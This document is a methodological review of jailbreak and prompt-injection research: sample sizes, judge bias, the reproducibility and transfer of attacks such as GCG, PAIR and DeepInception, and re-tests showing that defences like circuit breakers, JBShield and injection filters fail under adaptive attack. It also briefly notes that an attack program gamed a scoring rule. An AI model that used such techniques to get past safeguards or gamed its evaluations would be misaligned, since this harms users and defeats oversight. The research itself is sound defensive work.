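*Model deprecations* (Anthropic, 2026) promises at least 60 days' notice before Anthropic retires a model and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. The automated attacks on image defences in *AutoAdvExBench* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic has since retired all three. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point. Some cloud companies that offer Claude set their own retirement dates, so a model may remain available there longer.

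A provider can remove a setting while a model is still available. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and testers often set it to zero to get the same answer each time. Since October 2026, the newest version of Anthropic's API has rejected any request that sets the temperature. Researchers repeating an older zero-temperature test on that version will have to sample many answers and compare the rates.

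Testers who access a model through an intermediary may also record the wrong model if they rely on the name in its menu. Make, a platform for automating tasks, announced in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that it would send requests for several retired GPT-4 snapshots to GPT-4.1, although its menus might still show the old names.

Anyone with a copy of a public model's weights can test it indefinitely, which is a strong reason for a study of hosted models to include at least one public model. However, success on one family of models may not carry over to another.

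### Which requests, and how many

Test sets of harmful requests are small. AdvBench, one of the most widely used, has 520 requests, StrongREJECT has 313 and JailbreakBench has 100. Many researchers use only part of a set. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests and often did not adequately explain the selection.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests. The estimated rate is 50%, and the usual 95% confidence interval is

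$$0.50\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.50\times0.50}{150}}\;=\;0.50\pm0.08$$

or about 42% to 58%. An exact binomial calculation by Beyer and colleagues gives almost the same answer, 41.7% to 58.3%. If another attack succeeds on 56% of the requests, its lead could easily be luck. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many requests, or 600.

The calculation treats the requests as independent random draws from everything an attacker might ask, which real test sets are not. AdvBench, for example, contains many requests with nearly the same structure, so 150 of them may provide no more information than a much smaller number of varied requests, and the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

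Few researchers report uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks in general. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Beyer and colleagues re-examined OpenAI's published comparison of its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One test measured how often each model unnecessarily refused 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. By their reading of the chart, o1 handled 232 correctly and Claude 222. The difference has a p-value of about 0.12, so this test alone does not establish that o1 was better. OpenAI also had larger internal test sets, and Beyer and colleagues accept that OpenAI's overall conclusion was sound.

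A test with no successful attacks needs the same care. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result favours a low failure rate over one twice as high. For *n* independent requests and failure rates of *p* and *p*/2, the strength of the evidence is

$$\left(\frac{1-p/2}{1-p}\right)^{n}$$

With 520 requests, a test is about 14 times as likely to find no failures if the model fails 0.5% of the time as if it fails 1% of the time, so a clean result is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, and a clean result provides almost no evidence for either. A tenfold ratio would take about 460 requests for the first pair of rates and 4,600 for the second. Tests of the usual size can therefore be informative about common failures, but they are too small to measure rare and catastrophic ones.

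The content of the requests also affects the result. AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are legal in some places, and a developer may have decided to let its model answer them. StrongREJECT reduced this problem by starting from rules that several developers shared. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use test sets and argue that the choice of requests determines what counts as harm. They found that practitioners tended to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is.

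Many sets also supply the opening words of a compliant answer, and attacks such as GCG try to make the model begin with those words. Beyer and colleagues tried a standard opening with a harmless request and found that it was much less natural for some models than for others. A model that normally starts its answers differently can seem harder to attack for this reason alone.

### How many attempts

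If every answer to a request has the same chance of being harmful, the formula given at the start of this report shows how quickly repeated attempts raise the success rate. Requests are rarely so uniform. Suppose that half of them never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average for a single attempt is 1%, but with 100 attempts per request the success rate is

$$\tfrac12\times\left(1-0.98^{100}\right)\approx 43\%$$

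Applying the formula to the 1% average would give 63%. Readers therefore cannot convert a one-attempt rate into a 100-attempt rate without the results for each request.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repeated sampling without using any jailbreak. They sent 50 harmful AdvBench requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2 7B. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero. They then sampled 100 answers per request at a temperature of 0.8, Ollama's default. A judge based on another language model, Qwen3-30B, found at least one success for half of the requests.

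If a paper reports a 50% success rate for a jailbreak with 100 attempts, the jailbreak itself could have added nothing. Checking this would require giving the unaltered requests 100 attempts as well.

Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one out of 100 harmless answers about 63% of the time. In the Llama 2 experiment, a manual review put the success rate at about 42%, compared with the judge's 50%, so most of the increase was probably real. However, the review was informal and relied on one author's opinion of what counted as a success.

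Changing the number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna 7B, another public model, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which places the request inside a fictional story, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. DeepInception succeeded 32% of the time with one answer per request, and the rewriting attack succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25. When both were limited to five answers, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack also had only one starting point instead of five under this limit, so the smaller number of answers may not explain the whole drop.

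Attacks that use the same number of answers can still differ in effort. Some use a second language model to write prompts, or need a lot of computation before they submit anything. A plot of success against the number of attempts or the amount of computation is more informative than a single figure at whatever budget the researchers had.

Most researchers test a single answer produced by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Chat services normally sample their answers. If a model has a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer to a request, a greedy test may never show it, but about one in 20 users who send that request would receive it.

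### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Nguyen and colleagues also tested eight attacks on three public models, using the same 50 requests, and scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each answer a risk score. Qwen3-30B scored each answer using the StrongREJECT instructions, which cover whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. The table shows results for five of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

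| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (another model refines the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks by the first two methods and the worst by the third, apparently because many of the answers contained no refusal but gave the attacker nothing useful. In a sample of 50 answers from Vicuna, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

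No method was always the strictest. The classifier rejected every DeepInception answer, while the Qwen3 judge accepted more than a third. The methods differed in how they picked from several answers to the same request, so the table compares whole scoring procedures, not just judges. Qwen3-30B also helped to run two of the attacks, PAIR and persuasive rewording, so it is a less independent judge of them.

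The choice of judge could change which attack or model comes out ahead. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, one from HarmBench and one from StrongREJECT, on 5.27 million answers from 25 models and 10 attacks. The StrongREJECT judge gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition. A consistent gap would usually preserve rankings, but this one varied with the attack and model, with biases reaching 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models.

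Only a comparison with human labels can show which judge is more accurate. OpenAI's comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet included this check on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

| Scoring | o1 resisted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| Human reviewers | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The automated judge rated o1 clearly safer than Claude, but the human labels show almost no difference. The results differ because the judge wrongly marked down Claude far more often than o1. Testing more requests would not have removed this bias, and would only have made the comparison look more certain. Beyer and colleagues calculated the p-values themselves and again estimated the automated figures from a chart.

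The arithmetic behind such errors is simple. Let *t* be the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate} = s\,t + f\,(1-t)$$

Suppose an attack truly succeeds 10% of the time on each of two models, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes on both. If the judge also wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes on the first model and 20% on the second, the measured success rates are 13.5% and 27%. The second model then looks twice as vulnerable, even though the attack works equally often on both.

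Researchers need to check a judge on each attack and each model they compare. Beyer and colleagues recommend reading about 100 answers by hand for a new method. That is enough to expose a badly biased judge, but not to measure its accuracy precisely. For example, if the judge agrees with the reviewers on 90 of 100 answers, the 95% interval for its accuracy is roughly 82% to 95%. Researchers also need to count the judge's false alarms and misses separately, because false alarms raise the measured attack success rate and misses lower it.

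Evertz and colleagues found that 15 of the 72 papers they reviewed definitely or probably relied on labels from a language model without adequate validation, though nine of the 15 discussed the risk.

### The case for small and imperfect tests

Fully standardised tests would take a great deal of computation. With its default settings, GCG runs the target model about 256,000 times for each request. Testing all 400 HarmBench requests would take more than 100 million runs for one model in one configuration. If reviewers demanded this for every template, quantisation level and snapshot, few university researchers could publish in the field.

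Beyer and colleagues accept that small tests can be enough when the effect is large. If an attack succeeds on 45 of 50 requests, the 95% interval is about 78% to 97%, which easily refutes a claim that the model almost never fails. The same test would be too small to show whether that attack is better than one that succeeded on 42.

A well-chosen attack can also make up for a small number of requests. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A passive list of requests would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide the same evidence about a 0.1% failure rate. These percentages are invented, and researchers seldom know how often their attack succeeds on safe models, but Kaur is right to favour strong attacks over long lists of weak ones.

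Choosing questions carefully may also help. Beyer and colleagues cite work in which results on 100 chosen questions closely predicted scores on a general knowledge test of more than 15,000. This is less certain to work for attacks, whose success can depend on details as small as a space token.

Standardisation has its own risks. The faulty attacks in DEEPSEC distorted every comparison on that platform, and a shared judge biased towards one kind of model would also distort the comparisons that relied on it. Beyer and colleagues add that researchers often avoid existing toolboxes because they are inflexible, hard to learn and poorly maintained.

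One proposed compromise is to provide a small fixed portion of each test set for development and to base a paper's main claims on the full set. This seems sensible, because arbitrary subsets only shift work to later teams, each of which has to re-run all the earlier methods on its own subset before it can compare results.

Cost is much less of an obstacle to documentation. Writing down a commit identifier or a system message takes minutes. Saving the model's answers is also cheap, and lets others apply a better judge later without repeating the attack. If the provider has retired a hosted model, saved answers may be the only evidence left to check.

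### What a paper needs to state

Evertz, Beyer, Nguyen and their colleagues all recommend reporting rules, and their lists overlap a good deal. Ulurmak and Kurban add that researchers should fix the number of attempts before the test, which stops them from choosing the most flattering number afterwards. For others to check a success rate, a paper needs to give at least:

- the exact model, with the snapshot, dates of access and access route for a hosted model, or the source, commit, quantisation level and any fine-tuning for a public one;
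- the chat template, the full system message, and the temperature, length limit and other generation settings;
- the test requests, or the name of the set and the rule for choosing from it;
- the attack code, its settings and any filter on the attack text;
- the maximum number of answers per request, the stopping rule, and any other models or tools the attack used;
- the definition of success, the judge's exact version, instructions and threshold, and how it chose among several answers;
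- the judge's false alarms and misses on a sample labelled by people, for each attack and model compared;
- the number of successes and the total, whether these count requests or single answers, and a confidence interval;
- the result for the same requests without the attack, with the same number of attempts.

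## Whether jailbreak results can be repeated and carry over to other models

When a paper reports a success rate in that much detail, another team can check whether the attack reaches that rate on the original model and whether it works on other models. A jailbreak may pass the first check and fail the second, for instance if it works 90% of the time on GPT-4o but never on any other model.

### Thirty jailbreaks rebuilt by agents

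In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents re-implement 30 published jailbreaks. One agent reads the paper and writes a plan, a second turns the plan into code, and a third compares the code with the plan and sends back any errors it finds. This took 28 minutes per attack on average. The agents could also consult the original researchers' code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for the other 8.

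Fang and colleagues picked one published result per attack, usually for the newest GPT model in the paper's main table, and matched its requests, target model, settings and judge as closely as they could. On average, the new success rate was 0.26 percentage points higher than the published one. Individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points and averaged 5.7 points in absolute value.

The mean is close to zero because differences in opposite directions cancel. If one attack comes out 20 points too high and another 20 points too low, the mean difference is zero, although neither new result matches its paper. Of the 30 new rates, 18 were within 5 points of the published figure and six were more than 10 points away:

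| Attack | Original code available | Published rate | New rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | Yes | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | Yes | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | Yes | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | Yes | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | No | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | Yes | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

(Three of the differences printed in the paper do not match the rates beside them. Correcting them raises the average size to 5.9 points and leaves the mean at 0.26.)

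Some variation between results is unavoidable. If two teams each test an attack with a true success rate of 80% on 100 randomly drawn requests, their results will differ by about 4.5 percentage points on average through chance alone. Using the same requests reduces this difference, but the models' answers still vary from run to run.

Chance does not fully explain the differences, because they follow a pattern. On retesting, the 15 attacks with published rates above 90% averaged 3.2 points lower, and the other 15 averaged 3.7 points higher. An attack with a published rate near 100% has almost no room to rise. Luck may also have raised some of the highest published rates, and that luck is unlikely to recur in a second test.

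### How the design affects the average

If a new rate was more than 10 points too low, Fang and colleagues had a longer-running agent look for mistakes in the new code and fix them. The system kept the repaired version only if it did at least as well as before. Six attacks went through this extra round, and their average shortfall fell from 16.2 points to 7.6. This raised the mean difference across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, from about −1.5.

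Repairing a faulty reimplementation is reasonable, since a bug in the new code is not a fault in the original paper. But attacks that scored far above the original result did not get the same review. Four attacks overshot by more than 10 points, and if a review had halved those gaps, the overall mean would have been about −0.8. Fang and colleagues attribute SATA-MLM's extra 20 points partly to stronger retries, so the agents had improved that attack instead of repeating it.

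Having the original code also made a difference. Attacks with code averaged 2.0 points above their published results, while those without it averaged about 4.5 points below. Nearly three quarters of the 30 attacks had code, compared with 40% of the machine learning papers in the 2023 survey of security conferences. If only 40% of the attacks had come with code, the same group averages would give an overall mean of about −1.9 points.

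Fang and colleagues tested the effect of code directly by rebuilding five attacks both with and without the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code, while the published average was 77.0%. For GTA, a complicated attack that uses several turns of conversation, code raised the success rate from about 51% to 100%. They chose some of the five attacks because the rebuilt versions had shown unusually high success rates, so the average benefit of code is probably smaller than these results suggest.

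The agents can also cause a poor result. When Fang and colleagues switched the language model that wrote the plans to Kimi K2.5, ReNeLLM's rate fell from 72.4% to 54.0% and GTA's from 100% to 46%. ReNeLLM's published rate lies between its two new ones, so the attack seemed stronger than reported with the original planning model and weaker with Kimi K2.5.

Fang and colleagues included only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and only text attacks that do not need the target's gradients, which excludes GCG. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, the target was GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The study is good evidence that other people can get close to most published success rates for this kind of attack, at least on those two models. It cannot show that the original judges were right, because the re-tests used the original scoring rules where possible.

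### The same attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and the same GPT-4o judge throughout. Twenty attacks had success rates of at least 50% on six or more models, and 13 of those reached at least 70% on six or more. The strongest exceeded 90% on as many as eight models.

That is a fairly strong result, but one of the ten models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was very easy to attack. Every attack succeeded at least 50% of the time on it, so each attack needed only five of the other nine models to reach six.

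Average success over the 30 attacks was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 71.4% on Qwen3 14B, a public model from Alibaba, but 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on gpt-oss-120b, a public model from OpenAI. A paper would report an average of 75% if it tested only the first three models and 19% if it tested only the last two.

These averages hide severe weaknesses in the stronger models. Half of the attacks never succeeded on gpt-oss-120b, but one called Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time. Six attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.1, but JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded on 94% of requests. JAIL-CON-CIT never succeeded on gpt-oss-120b and always succeeded on Qwen3 14B.

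Even the ranking of attacks changed with the target model. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts based on the model's answers had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that sample many variants of a prompt. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with 26.8% for the revising attacks and 50.9% for the sampling attacks. A result on one model is therefore a poor guide to which attack will do best on another.

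The age of an attack may explain part of this variation, because developers can train new models to resist published attacks. DeepInception and TAP, both from 2023, never succeeded on GPT-5.1, while JAIL-CON-CIT dates from October 2025. But age cannot explain all of it, because AIR, from 2024, still succeeded 78% of the time.

### Running an attack again and reusing its output

In the ten-model test, Fang and colleagues ran every attack from scratch on each model. Six of the 30 attacks adapt to the target's answers, so the prompts they produced differed between models. The test shows how widely a method works, but not whether a prompt found on one model transfers to another.

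The difference matters most for GCG. Its search needs the target's gradients, so an attacker cannot run it on a hosted model, but can run it on a public model and send the finished text to the hosted one. Suppose a new GCG search succeeds on 80% of requests on each of ten public models, but each finished text works on only 5% of requests on other models. GCG would be a serious threat to all ten public models but a minor one to hosted models.

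Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG and reported that the texts it produces transfer widely. They ran the search twice on two sizes of Vicuna, and once on those two models plus two Guanaco models. They then added the texts to 388 new requests, which they sent to hosted models.

| What they sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
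|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With one text, from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| With one text, from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four texts works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The figures that Zou and colleagues emphasised are close to those in the last row, which gives the attacker up to four tries per request. A single text worked on about a third to a half of requests to GPT-3.5 and about a third of those to GPT-4. For PaLM 2, they also checked eight answers and counted a success if any complied. The results leave little doubt that attacks can transfer, since one text raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 1.8% to at least 34%. But they did not transfer to every model, as they almost always failed on Claude 2.

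### The 2024 re-test

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 public models. They repeated the trigger search three times on each of the three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, with 25 requests. They isolated the effect of the added text by subtracting the success rate of the requests without it. They classified responses with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful text, whereas Zou and colleagues had looked for refusal phrases.

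Some texts transferred to MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average gain was zero. Each source set had only 75 attempts (three texts on 25 requests), so zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. That is still far below the rate Zou and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5.

Meade and colleagues closely matched the 2023 figures for Vicuna, matched those for Llama 2 less closely, and reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 using the original scoring method. They saw little transfer to GPT-4, but OpenAI could have changed the model or added filters in the meantime. They did not find the 2023 results false, but they disputed the general claim that GCG's search is reliable and that the texts it finds transfer consistently. They called transfer consistent only if a text worked on most other models, and the search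 reliable only if most runs found a good text, and GCG met neither standard.

Attack texts transferred worst to the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, which had all gone through preference optimisation, in which a developer trains a model to favour the better of several answers. The texts transferred to many of the other models, with exceptions such as OpenChat 3.5 7B. Meade and colleagues also studied models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. To compare the two methods, they trained the base version of Llama 2 to imitate the finished chat model's answers. Without an attack, this copy gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests, almost as few as the original, but GCG broke it much more easily. Transfer results may therefore depend heavily on which kind of safety training the tested models have had.

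Transfer failed partly because some searches found texts that barely worked even on the model used to find them. The three texts found using Llama 2 13B raised the success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of them had no effect, so there was no reason to expect those two to work on other models. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and a longer or better search might have found texts that do transfer.

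*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a 2026 study, avoids this problem by counting only cases in which the search had succeeded on its source model. GCG texts found on Qwen3 4B worked about 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, where texts designed to work on many tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time. Prompt injection has a different goal from jailbreaking, but the result is consistent with Meade and colleagues' finding that transfer to unrelated models is unreliable.

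### When transfer happens

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why some suffixes transfer and others do not. The study ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small public models, then tested the resulting 10,000 suffixes per model on the other requests.

They measured how each text changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. The average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones gives a "refusal direction" *v*. If *a* is the activation for a plain request and *a′* the activation after adding the text, the text's push away from refusal is

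$$\text{push}=\langle a,v\rangle-\langle a',v\rangle$$

where the angle brackets measure how far an activation points along *v*. Texts with a larger push were more likely to work on new requests in all four models. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation.

There is less evidence about transfer between models, because Ball and colleagues examined only one pair. Texts from Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than the other way round, so results in one direction may not hold in the other. The push also predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes in the opposite direction to find any clear predictor.

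Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, covered many more models but did not focus on GCG. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 requests and sent the resulting 10,329 fixed prompts to 20 public models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, sampling ten answers to each prompt. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether both represented the same harmless prompts as close neighbours.

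For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues tested how well a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never poor for very similar models, but was sometimes good and sometimes poor for dissimilar ones. The test measures whether the same prompts tend to work on both models, so a pair can score well even if few prompts work on either.

They also tested whether similarity causes transfer. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. This made the two models more similar, and jailbreaks built on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. This may help explain the 2023 results, since Vicuna had learned from conversations with ChatGPT, and jailbreaks built on Vicuna transferred well to GPT-3.5. The finding also means an attacker can use a hosted model's ordinary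 answers to build a better stand-in for it.

### How many models a general claim needs

A single clear exception refutes a claim that an attack works on every model. Claims about "most models" are harder to settle. Suppose researchers define success in advance, for example as a rate of at least 50%, and draw *n* models at random from a stated population. If the attack succeeds on all of them, the lowest share of vulnerable models compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

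$$0.05^{1/n}$$

If an attack succeeds on every model in a random sample, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of models it works on is 37% for three models, 55% for five, 74% for ten and 90% for 29. Three successes out of three therefore do not establish that an attack works on most models, but five out of five narrowly do. Establishing that it works on at least nine models in ten takes 29 successes without a failure.

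Mixed results are much less informative. If an attack succeeds on six of ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the share of vulnerable models runs from about 26% to 88%. Many of the 20 attacks that passed the six-model mark in *Jailbreak Foundry* may work on most models, but the test cannot establish this for those that only just passed.

Researchers also rarely choose models at random, and results from related models are not independent evidence. Fang and colleagues tested ten models from only four developers, and five of the models were OpenAI's. Counting each developer once would be too strict, though, because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and gpt-oss-120b behaved completely differently. Similarity measurements like those of Angell and colleagues could better estimate how many distinct tests a set of models provides.

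Five models from five developers is a sensible minimum for a claim about most current chat models, provided the attack succeeds on all of them. The models need to differ in base model, size and method of safety training, and at least one needs to have resisted other attacks. Some should be public so that others can repeat the test. To claim that an attack transfers, a study can't use any of the test models in the search for the attack, and it needs to report results for close relatives of the source model separately. Even a good set goes out of date, and newer models have already replaced those in all of these studies.

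Testing more models does not make up for running the search only once. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than 1,000 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. If a paper reports only its best suffix, readers cannot tell whether another run would find one as good. Meade and colleagues ask researchers to state the number of runs and test the results on many models. Reporting every run, including those that found nothing, would also show whether an attack failed on a new model because of a poor search or poor transfer.

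## How language-model defences fare under independent testing

Researchers who propose a defence for a language model usually test it with existing jailbreaks or prompt injections instead of adaptive attacks. Since 2024, outside researchers have re-tested more than twenty such defences, and most have failed against attacks that were stronger or just longer.

### Where the defences act

Prompt defences add instructions or markers to keep the model on the user's task. Training defences use examples of attacks to teach the model to refuse harmful requests or ignore planted instructions. Some defences train the model to disrupt harmful patterns in its activations, or monitor the activations for signs of an attack. Filters are separate models that block suspicious inputs or outputs.

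The designers of these defences mostly claim that an attacker who can only send text will rarely succeed. The designers of a further group of training defences make the stronger claim that a model will stay safe even if someone downloads its weights and trains it on harmful examples.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The largest re-test of the first kind is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They chose twelve defences that use a wide range of techniques and kept to each original paper's test where they could. They used HarmBench for jailbreaks and AgentDojo for most of the prompt injections. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which planted text is meant to make an AI agent misuse tools such as email.

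Most of the attacks were automated searches, in which a program generated a text, checked how the defended system responded, and revised the text. The AgentDojo results below are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt: marks the text the model should trust | 99% |
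| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt: repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt: adds text optimised to block known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Training: disrupts activations linked to harmful output | 100% |
| StruQ | Training: teaches the model to ignore planted instructions | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training: same aim, for agents | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 90% |
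| PromptGuard | Filter | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter, hosted by Google | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Filter: checks whether an input stops a second model from repeating a secret word | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Filter: runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 89% |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign, for example, reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing how it works, but the search still succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without that knowledge, and 95% with it.

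The researchers had to check the successful attacks by hand because the program attacking StruQ had at one point learned to raise its score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring rule, which showed nothing useful about the defence.

The researchers also attacked the undefended models to see how much each defence helped. They used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each.

| Defence | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
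|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The paper concludes that prompt defences added no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini by 28 percentage points, which is nearly four standard errors. The search results varied a lot between runs and the researchers ran the search only once per scenario, so the true effect could be smaller. They also expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini.

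PIGuard resisted attacks best of the filters, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. A filter that blocks a lot of legitimate work will also block some attacks.

Like the thirteen image defences defeated in 2020, these twelve were deliberately chosen for variety, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail. The researchers also left out one promising type. In "plan-then-execute" designs such as CaMeL, the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions cannot add new ones, and the attacks would have been guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Although these designs suit only a limited range of tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do, they are an important exception to the idea that every defence breaks.

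### What human testers added

The same team ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote the planted text and could watch what the agent did, but were not told whether a defence was in place. Every challenge had at least one participant who succeeded.

The participants together succeeded on all 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it compares the combined results of up to several hundred people with a single run of a program. Only three individuals attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. One person was therefore about as good as the program, and human testing did better largely because many people tried different ideas.

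### Circuit breakers from claim to re-test

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a defence that trains a model to redirect its activations when they start to resemble those behind harmful output. The paper made the unusually strong claim that the defence resists even an attacker who can alter the vectors that represent the input tokens inside the model, which allows far more than typing text does. In the paper's own tests, this attack succeeded on only 15.7% of requests for a Mistral 7B model and 9.6% for Llama 3 8B.

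Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these figures suspicious because such unrestricted attacks nearly always succeed in other fields. They changed the attack's optimiser and starting point, without adding computation, and the success rates rose to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also sampled 20 answers per request during the attack, both rates reached 100%. The extra sampling gave the attacker more tries than the original test had, but the first two changes were enough to refute the original claim.

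They used the original evaluation script and judge, and read 40 of the answers themselves. The judge had mislabelled one of the 20 answers it counted as successes and three of the 20 it counted as failures.

The released weights and code made this re-test much easier. Schwinn and Geisler thanked the defence's designers for releasing them and for helping with the evaluation. They acknowledged that the attack is unrealistic against a hosted model, because only someone who holds the weights can alter a model's internal vectors. The attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers.

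That left open whether circuit breakers would stop an attacker who could only send text. *The Attacker Moves Second* got its 100% result by sending only text, but the search for that text also used the probabilities the model gave to particular words, which an ordinary chat user can't see.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield monitors a model's activations and gives each prompt two scores, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak. It flags the prompt only if both are high. Its designers reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings, even against a version of GCG adapted to the defence.

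Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, could not repeat that adaptive test because the JBShield paper did not describe it in detail and its code was not public. They designed their own attack, which kept one of the two scores low while weakening the model's tendency to refuse. On Llama 3 8B, its success rate was up to 53.4% against JBShield's detector in the main tests, and up to 30.7% against a second part of JBShield that adjusts the activations of suspicious prompts.

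The 53.4% success rate excludes 12 of the 100 requests, for which the search found no usable text. Counting them as failures gives 47%. A simpler attack that targeted only JBShield's score had a reported rate of 50%, but this excludes six requests and also falls to 47% when they are counted as failures. The results therefore don't show that the more elaborate attack was better, although either one refutes the 0% claim.

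JBShield reads the activations of an ordinary public model and takes only about 90 example prompts to set up, so the re-test needed no special weights from JBShield's designers. It did need Llama 3's weights, because the attack uses gradients.

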